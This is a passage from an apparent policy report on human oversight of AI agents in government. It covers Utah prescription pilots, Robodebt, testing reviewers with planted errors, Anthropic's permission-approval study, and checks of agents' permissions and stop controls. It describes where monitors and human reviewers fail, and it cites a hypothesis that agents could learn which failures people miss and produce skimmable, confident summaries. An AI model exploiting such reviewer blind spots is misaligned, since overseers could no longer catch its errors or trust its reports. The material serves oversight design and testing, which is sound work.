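A department that can't staff its oversight could run fewer agents. The Library of Congress already limits its AI experiments in a similar way. Natalie Buda Smith, its director of digital strategy, told the summit that it often receives too many proposals and can take only as many as it can support. Agencies could also spend some of the time AI saves on checking it. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average.

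The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, has chosen to expand its use of AI agents. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously there. The agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, had said in February that bots could do the work of more than a dozen employees but that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy. He wanted employees to be trained to trust AI appropriately, and he wanted AI to support decisions without making them (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*).

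The figure of 200 is a poor guide to how much oversight the Defense Logistics Agency needs. The agency also runs a programme for employees to automate their own office tasks with commercial tools and standard templates, and the total may include some of these simpler bots. A bot that copies a stock number from one form to another needs an occasional check, whereas an agent that orders parts needs a spending limit and somebody on duty. An inspector would learn more from a list of each agent's owner, permissions and working hours.

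The agency opened a centre in July 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) reports that the centre's director, Major General Stephanie Howard, expects employees' fear to be the main obstacle, and that its deputy director says AI is never intended to replace staff. Fear can also damage oversight, because employees who believe their managers need an agent to succeed may keep quiet about its mistakes. The centre is due to disband after 18 months, in early 2028, and every agent still running then will need an owner elsewhere in the agency.

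Many others are in the same position as these agencies. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), from the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, officials from several countries agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Utah's gradual withdrawal of physicians

Utah is reducing human review in stages. Since October 2026, adults there have been able to get a first prescription for acne from an AI system run by Nolla Health, without visiting a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that for the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

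Utah has approved similar pilots for renewing existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives figures for Doctronic's pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce gives figures for Legion's.

| Pilot | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First stage, 100 patients | Daily in the second stage, 500 patients | Weekly sample |
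| Doctronic, renewals for chronic conditions | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Soon after issue | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |

Legion's thresholds are the easiest to verify. Physicians may disagree with the AI on at most four of the first 250 requests and at most nine of the next 1,000. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. At 96%, clinicians would disagree on ten of 250 requests, so Nolla would fail Legion's first test. Somebody should examine those disagreements, but failing wouldn't make Nolla more dangerous, because two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient. A pilot that advanced based only on the number of patients would do so however often the physician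 objected.

A physician who reads the AI's recommendation before looking at the photographs may agree with it because of automation bias. The physician's independence matters too, and Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is on the team overseeing its pilot. A reviewer with no tie to the company would give the state better evidence, even if Fadul is an excellent reviewer.

Once fewer cases are reviewed, patients depend mostly on the restrictions on what the system can do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only topical treatments, doesn't handle severe acne, and must choose from treatment plans approved in advance. These restrictions apply to every patient, including those not in the weekly sample.

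The Doctronic pilot led to a dispute about who has the authority to stop such a system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter that recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal. It also notes that the board's role is advisory.

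The officials' argument was reasonable for the first phase, but it no longer applies once that phase ends. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, notes that the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. This is mildly reassuring about the AI, but those incidents occurred under full review. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, though continuous review by bored physicians might not be much better. A more practical worry is how Utah would restore full review. The state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the Doctronic pilot, but if sampling uncovers a serious fault, it will need physicians who are free to start approving prescriptions again that week.

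Nolla's system may need federal review as well as state approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and raised the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs that review.

### How the human checks failed in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no AI in the modern sense. The Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax office income records to find overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax data often gave only a yearly total, which the department spread evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were on benefits.

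Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation and the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describe why several groups that could have stopped the claims did not.

- Compliance officers used to investigate a mismatch before raising a debt, and could ask the employer for payroll records. The online system could raise a debt without an officer examining the case.
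- Benefit recipients could correct the figures, but they had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If someone didn't reply, the system used the average. The early letters left out the number of the helpline set up for these cases.
- Members of an appeals tribunal overturned debts from 2017 onwards because an average didn't prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The department neither appealed nor applied the reasoning to other people, and the tribunal didn't publish these decisions.
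- Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. An outside firm went further in August 2018, in draft advice that officials never asked it to finish. The scheme continued for another 15 months.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also raised her concerns with the head of the department in early 2017, without stopping the scheme.

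Nobody below the department's leadership had both good reason to think the debts were wrong and the power to halt them all. The tribunal could correct one debt at a time, while the system produced thousands a week. An agency that uses an AI agent today can close this gap by making one official responsible for every decision overturned on appeal. That official should look for other cases with the same fault and be able to pause the agent while doing so. The agency should also never treat a claimant's silence as agreement with the agent's decision.

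### Maven and the war on Iran

In war, there is less time for review and a mistake can kill people. The US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

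The cause of that strike is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

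A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have chosen targets beforehand. Even with proof that a person approved the strike, investigators would need to know how old the images were, what warnings the approver saw, and whether there was time to act on them before they could judge whether the oversight was adequate.

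### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The safety driver whom prosecutors charged after the Uber crash in Arizona was in this position.

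One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on their panel went out, operators thought a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the panel was misleading. A benefits officer with eight minutes and a faulty summary is in much the same position, and the refusal carries the officer's name.

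Naming nobody would still be a mistake, because a claimant whose money has stopped needs to know who can restore it, and a court needs to know whose decision it is examining. Sidney argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Robodebt illustrates the opposite danger to the one Elish describes, because so many officials had a part in it that Australia needed a royal commission to establish who had known what.

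Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in February 2026 that government departments remain accountable for discriminatory outputs from AI they deploy. The uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) also records Narayan saying that people can seek redress through routes that include the courts and the data protection regulator. Narayan was less sure whether these routes could cope with harm on a massive scale and called this "an ongoing area of concern". When asked what powers the Government Digital Service has to enforce standards across departments, the minister offered to write to the committee.

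In Utah's acne pilot, a patient whom the system physically harms can still seek a remedy from the company under any law that the state hasn't expressly waived, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement grants temporary relief from some rules and states that it isn't an endorsement. It lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it.

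An agency can avoid making its reviewers a crumple zone by holding each person responsible only for what they control. Reviewers should answer for carelessness in cases they had the time and information to judge. The official who sets the workload and the agent's permissions should answer for errors that no reviewer could reasonably have caught. The agency should correct the claimant's award without waiting to find out who was at fault.

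Redress also shouldn't depend on claimants discovering the fault themselves, as it largely did in Robodebt. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that the state and its suppliers should be responsible for finding faults. The proposals include mandatory incident reports, regular audits, and expiry dates for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

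### Reviewing the reviewers

Agencies usually monitor an AI system's accuracy more closely than the behaviour of the people who check it. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation advises them to check periodically how reviewers engage with AI, as well as how the AI performs. This is good advice because Bainbridge's "irony of automation" suggests that reviewers may become less effective as the AI improves.

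The benefits agency could run such a review every month. Someone from outside the team responsible for the backlog would pick a few dozen decisions and check which documents the officer opened, in what order, and whether the written reasons refer to anything the agent hadn't mentioned. They would also sit with officers during a busy afternoon, when shortcuts are most likely, and repeat the review after any change to the model or the screen.

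Managers should treat what they find as evidence about the workload and the software before they treat it as evidence about individuals. If the agency punishes quick decisions, officers will learn to leave cases open while they do something else, and if it counts opened documents, they will open documents without reading them.

The review should also cover tasks that look too minor to need one. The ministry lists checking applications for completeness among the lower-risk uses of AI, which is probably right for many licences, but in a benefits office a payslip wrongly marked as missing can close a claim. New Zealanders have a legal right to ask how a public body reached a decision about them, so the ministry wants agencies to document the part AI played. This gives agencies a reason to keep records of completeness checks too.

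Records of reviewers' behaviour can show that an officer opened the payslip and spent ten minutes on the case, but finding out whether the officer would have noticed a wrong figure requires a test with known errors.

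## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers notice wrong figures by planting some and counting how many they catch. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, described in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The system adds realistic but fictional threats to the X-ray images that screeners examine, then tells them which ones they found or missed. Overseers of AI agents need such a test because so much depends on them. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

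### What sign-offs and override rates leave out

Attendance records and sign-offs show that a reviewer was on duty and pressed a button, but not whether the decision was right. Ben Green raised this problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore help governments justify using faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

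A careful reviewer and one who reads nothing can have the same override rate, the share of the system's proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose 3% of an agent's proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 75% of the wrong proposals and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones has an override rate of about 12%. So does a reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 12% of proposals at random.

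| Out of 1,000 proposals | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught, out of 30 | about 23 | about 4 |
| Correct proposals rejected, out of 970 | 97 | about 116 |
| Total overrides | about 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

The careful reviewer's override rate is (0.03 × 0.75) + (0.97 × 0.10) = 0.1195, or about 12%. Most of the overridden proposals are correct, so the rate would fall only slightly if the agent improved. If 1% of proposals were wrong instead of 3%, it would still be about 11%.

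A very low override rate is ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The system may usually have been right, or the officers may have stopped questioning its recommendations. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort jobseekers. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

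### Planting errors that look real and do no harm

The best errors to seed are mistakes the agent has already made, which the organisation knows about from appeals, complaints and audits. The choice of errors strongly affects the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants fixed 75% of the errors planted in a coding agent's work in one task and 8% in another. An office could raise its score almost as high as it wanted by choosing easy errors, so someone outside the review team should choose the mix of errors in advance.

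The mix of planted errors should include missing information as well as wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. People may be better than these systems at spotting gaps, but an officer also has little to alert them when a payslip is missing from a file.

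Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell a test case from a real one. It is fair to tell staff that tests happen, but not when or on which cases. Test cases should arrive through the normal queue in the normal format, and they should be few, because people who expect traps check more carefully. One of Dissanayake's participants, after learning of a missed error, thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and became more thorough.

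The test must also cause no harm if the reviewer approves the error. When the AI company Anthropic tested how people approve commands, it changed only the text they saw, so nothing dangerous ran when they approved a dangerous command. A benefits office could use altered copies of closed claims, with fictional claimants and a marker that reviewers can't see. The payment and letter systems would block any case with that marker, and the office should check that they do before the test begins. If a reviewer phones the employer named on a fictional payslip, someone on the test team has to answer. The office should also keep seeded cases out of its statistics on claimants.

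The office also needs to plant cases it knows to be correct, such as closed claims on which two experienced officers independently agreed. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a reviewer who catches many errors is good at spotting them or just rejects many cases.

If an automated monitor decides which cases a person reviews, planting errors in the reviewer's queue tests the reviewer but not the monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an AI agent's activity and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss. It also proposes measuring the time from the agent's action to the repair, since a mistake found after a month may already have done its damage.

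The results of a single round of testing go out of date. In the hypothetical benefits agency, seeding three errors a day among the 200 proposed refusals would give 60 in four working weeks and take about 36 minutes of reviewers' time a day. Spreading the errors out would also test reviewers in late afternoons and busy weeks, which a one-day exercise would miss. The agency should compare results before and after any change to the agent, the screen or the workload, and replace errors that reviewers have begun to recognise.

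### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong cases from correct ones and the reviewer's readiness to reject cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to the oversight of AI in 2025. In this theory, each case gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is, and the reviewer rejects every case that looks worse than some threshold. Wrong cases look worse on average, but some wrong cases look better than some correct ones.

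The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong cases that the reviewer rejects, which is the same as the detection rate. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct cases that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity *d′* and the decision threshold *c* are then:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong cases seem to the reviewer, in standard deviations, and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The threshold is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to reject and negative for one who rejects readily. The formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong cases follow normal curves of equal width, which is only an approximation.

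Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors and reject 6 of 60 cases known to be correct. Then *H* is 75% and *F* is 10%, the same as for the careful reviewer in the table. Since z(0.75) is about 0.674 and z(0.10) is about −1.282, *d′* is about 1.96 and *c* is about 0.30. The random reviewer has the same override rate as the careful one but rejects 12% of both incorrect and correct cases, so *d′* is zero.

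If a manager tells these reviewers to be stricter, they might catch 84% of the errors but also reject 16% of the correct cases. Their sensitivity would stay the same, but their threshold would fall to about zero. The change could still be worthwhile, because wrongly rejecting a proposed refusal takes up some of a colleague's time, while missing a wrong refusal can leave a family without its income. To improve sensitivity, reviewers need something that helps them tell errors from correct cases, such as the original documents, more knowledge or more time.

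Sixty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of the 60, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If they wrongly reject 6 of 60 correct cases, the interval for false alarms runs from about 5% to 20%. Estimates for one person are much less precise. An officer who catches 8 out of 10 errors has an interval from 49% to 94%, so a manager shouldn't rank officers on a month's results. If reviewers catch every error or reject no correct case, z becomes infinite, and analysts commonly avoid this by adding half a case to the count and one to the total.

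An average can also hide a serious weakness. The 45 errors caught might be 29 of 30 arithmetic mistakes and 16 of 30 misread payslips. The agency should report each important kind of error separately and set its minimum for the kind that hurts claimants most.

Once the agency has measured how often reviewers catch errors, it can also account for missed errors when reviewers report none. If reviewers catch 75% of serious errors and find none in 3,000 random cases, the agency can conclude only that such errors affect fewer than one case in 750.

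### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent and approved or rejected its requests to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

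This is strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers, but it has gaps. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated monitor, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject all requests, *d′* would be about 0.78. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

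Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at what people do when they miss an error. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%.

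Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so idleness doesn't explain the failures. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds, and a participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Five times participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve.

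People who resolved a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and typed for a smaller share of that time. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed whether someone would catch the error, which is a reason to be sceptical of any product that claims to measure oversight by watching the overseer's face.

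*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran a web-browsing agent themselves. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

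The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. The study tested the three designs on different tasks, so the gap may be partly due to differences in difficulty.

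For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks with both the old and new interfaces, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so accuracy rose only because there were two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figure might have paid for the new interface without catching any more errors.

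Wrong advice can also mislead people who know the subject well. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. Both studies concern single recommendations, and neither involved an agent.

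Reviewers may also see a problem and let it pass. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from an AI without that design, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

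That experiment measured whose advice people followed, so it doesn't show how often reviewers detect discrimination. An agency that wanted to measure this would need a different kind of planted error, because a reviewer usually can't recognise discrimination in a single file. The agency could plant pairs of cases that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex, send them to different reviewers, and compare the decisions.

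### How people approve and interrupt coding agents

Unlike experiments, usage data come from real work, but usually nobody knows which actions were wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point reduced the number of requests they see by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation whose policy requires approval of every command should therefore check its staff's settings before relying on the policy.

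The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that people still exercise some judgment, and that they engage more with a decision that shapes the whole task. But the two rates would differ even if people read plans and commands with equal care, because a plan is often a matter of taste, while most individual commands are routine and safe.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, compared new and experienced users. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rises to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often in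 complex tasks.

Experienced users may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, and become better at recognising it. But they may also attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. Without planted errors, the study can't measure how many mistakes they let through between interruptions. It is therefore weak evidence that staff in a government office would learn to intervene at the right moments.

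### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can examine them, and repeatedly approving them encourages quick, habitual judgments.

The paper adds that the damage could feed back into the AI. Developers often train or evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't measure it in any deployed agent.

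Much of the evidence the paper cites comes from other kinds of automation.

- For lost skill, it cites an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, a review of research on students who used AI chat systems, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot.
- For lost attention, it relies partly on experiments from the 1990s and on research into boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.
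- On agents themselves, it cites a 2026 study of experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites blog posts and other accounts by individual users.

The developer study and the experiments with planted errors support the claim that people oversee agents badly. The fall in Anthropic's figure from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue within a session. There is much less evidence that months of overseeing agents make people worse at their own work, because the cited studies of lost skill concern other uses of AI. To test this directly, researchers would need to measure officers' performance on unaided cases before they start overseeing an agent and again a year later, and compare them with similar officers who don't use one.

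Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan keeps changing. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The objection still has some force, because Dissanayake's participants resolved more silent defects in their second round than in their first. Employers shouldn't assume that reviewers will inevitably get worse at catching errors, or wait until they do before testing them.

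### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Some of the proposed remedies have direct evidence from agents, while others borrow it from aviation, medicine or psychology.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Tested on people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer approval requests | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests | Only indirectly |
| Independent context, with a judgment before seeing the AI's view | Less overreliance on single AI recommendations | Little |
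| A clearer display of the agent's work | No more wrong answers caught, and more misplaced confidence | Yes, with 12 people |
| Feedback on missed errors | Resolved defects rose from 28% to 51% | Yes, with 36 people but no comparison group |
| Rotation and breaks | Better attention in older experiments on monitoring | No direct test in these studies |
| Regular practice without AI | Follows from the research on lost skill | No direct test in these studies |

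Reducing approval requests is sensible even without a perfect experiment, because reviewers have limited time. Organisations can reduce them by restricting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* discusses sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools so that it can work without constant approvals. It describes them as safe but troublesome to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. Nobody seems to have shown that the same reviewer catches a larger share of errors when requests fall from, say, 100 a day to 20.

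Independent context, such as the original payslip, works best when reviewers record their own view before seeing the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in a 2021 experiment that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such systems. The experiment tested single recommendations, whereas an agent that has taken 25 actions is harder to judge independently. For a benefits claim, the officer could at least decide the income figure and the award before seeing the agent's, since these determine most of the outcome.

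After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects resolved then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Participants didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. The improvement is encouraging, but feedback may not explain all of it. Participants had also had more practice and now suspected traps, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

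Any such alertness may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so it is no more than a hint that a warning at the start of the day will do little by the afternoon.

Rotation and breaks have a longer history. In a 1996 flight simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people monitored an automated task better after doing it by hand for a while. An office can apply this cheaply by having officers decide some claims each week without the agent, which also keeps up their skills. Merely rotating people from one approval queue to another may bring no benefit.

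Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing better. An agency can limit these risks by reporting results by team and agreeing with staff beforehand how it will use individual results.

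An agency can also test the remedies itself with planted errors. It could randomly assign officers to the usual arrangement or a new one and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. It would need about 150 planted errors in each group, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 75% detection rate from a 60% one. At three a day across both groups, that takes 100 working days, so a small office may need to run the test jointly with others that use the same system.

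### From the laboratory to a government office

Laboratory studies can show that a capable person who is present, confident and busy checking may still miss an error, so a person's presence does not prove oversight. They can also compare two designs under the same conditions and show how people fail, which helps an agency choose which errors to plant when it tests reviewers.

We can't infer the detection rate of a particular government office from these studies. The participants were mostly programmers, technology workers and paid testers, often working for an hour or so on unfamiliar tasks. Benefits officers may do better because they know the rules and the usual ways a payslip can mislead, and because a real family depends on the result. One of Dissanayake's participants admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But officers may do worse because they face a backlog,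 monthly targets and a manager who wants the agent to succeed.

Errors are also far more common in the laboratory. Half of the answers in the last of the 12-person studies were wrong, and two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake's experiment contained a defect. An officer who sees 30 wrong proposals in 1,000 has much less reason to stay alert. According to the EDPS, it is well documented that people doing supervisory work become less vigilant when failures are rare. A detection rate measured with frequent errors therefore probably overstates the share of errors that reviewers would catch in an office where errors are rare.

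Planning studies for government offices sometimes lack data on how often reviewers correct errors and have to assume a rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag mistakes in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. When staff review only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors with a 60% correction rate and 21 with a 100% rate. When AI flags supplement ordinary review, 24 and 27 jurisdictions meet it.

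Trying several values is a reasonable way to handle an unknown, but a state can't learn from it which value describes its own staff. The simulation also assumes that 80% of the flags are real errors, so a reviewer who trusts every flag would usually be right. Nearly all of an agent's ordinary proposals are correct, so an officer checking them has a different job and needs a separate test.

Even a good test in the office covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and a new agent may fail in ways nobody has seen before. To find those failures, the agency needs appeals, complaints and occasional full reinvestigations of closed cases by people who haven't seen the agent's reasoning. It should then plant the new kinds of error in its next round of tests.

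## Checking an agent's limits, records and stop controls

Planted errors test the people who review an agent's work, but most of what an agent does never reaches a reviewer. In the hypothetical benefits agency, ten reviewers see about 276 of the 4,000 cases the agent handles each day, or 7%. In the other cases, claimants depend on what the agent's software account allows, whether the agent pauses where it should, what the records contain, and whether somebody can stop the agent. An assessor can test all of these directly, mostly with fictional claims.

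### From documented controls to tests

Buscemi and colleagues derived seven checks on human oversight from the EU AI Act, none of which is a test of behaviour. Three concern the people in charge: whether an operator can take over at any time, whether operators can supervise and intervene, and whether the organisation has defined and documented its oversight. Another three concern users, who should be able to give informed consent, set preferences, and switch AI functions on or off. The last check is for a tamper-evident log of the system's actions.

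Only the check on organisational oversight is limited to documents. An assessor could confirm the manual override by reading the user guide or by taking over from the agent partway through a claim, because the term "control" allows either method. The same applies to other safeguards that matter for agents, such as restricting access by role and transferring control to a person after a failure.

The tests listed under technical robustness are more demanding. They include "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in conditions close to real use. Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary, so an assessor can also test oversight this way and still follow their method.

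| Safeguard | Legal requirement it supports | Closest check in the mapping (all controls) | A test of the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Security of personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | Role-based access | Attempt forbidden actions from the agent's own account |
| Intervention points | Ability to intervene and override (AI Act, Article 14) | Supervisory control | Try to put a refusal into effect without a valid approval |
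| Records | Automatic logs (AI Act, Articles 12 and 26) | Tamper-evident logs | Rebuild past cases and compare them with the payment ledger |
| Stopping | A halt in a safe state (AI Act, Article 14) | Manual override; transfer to a person after failure | Stop the agent halfway through several claims |

### Permissions

An agent's permissions are what its software accounts allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. The assessor starts with an export of every permission the agent holds, including any it gets through a staff group, a software tool or another agent it can call. Each permission should match an action on the agency's approved list. The agency should remove any that doesn't, even if the agent has never used it.

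The assessor then logs in to the live system with the agent's credentials, without using the AI model, and attempts each prohibited action on a fictional claim. For the benefits agency, prohibited actions include changing bank details and deleting a record. Testing a limit on amounts takes several attempts. In the housing office, where the agent may change an award by up to £20 a week, the assessor would try £20, then £20.01, then two changes of £15 in the same week. Software that checks each change separately would block the £20.01 but wrongly allow both changes of £15.

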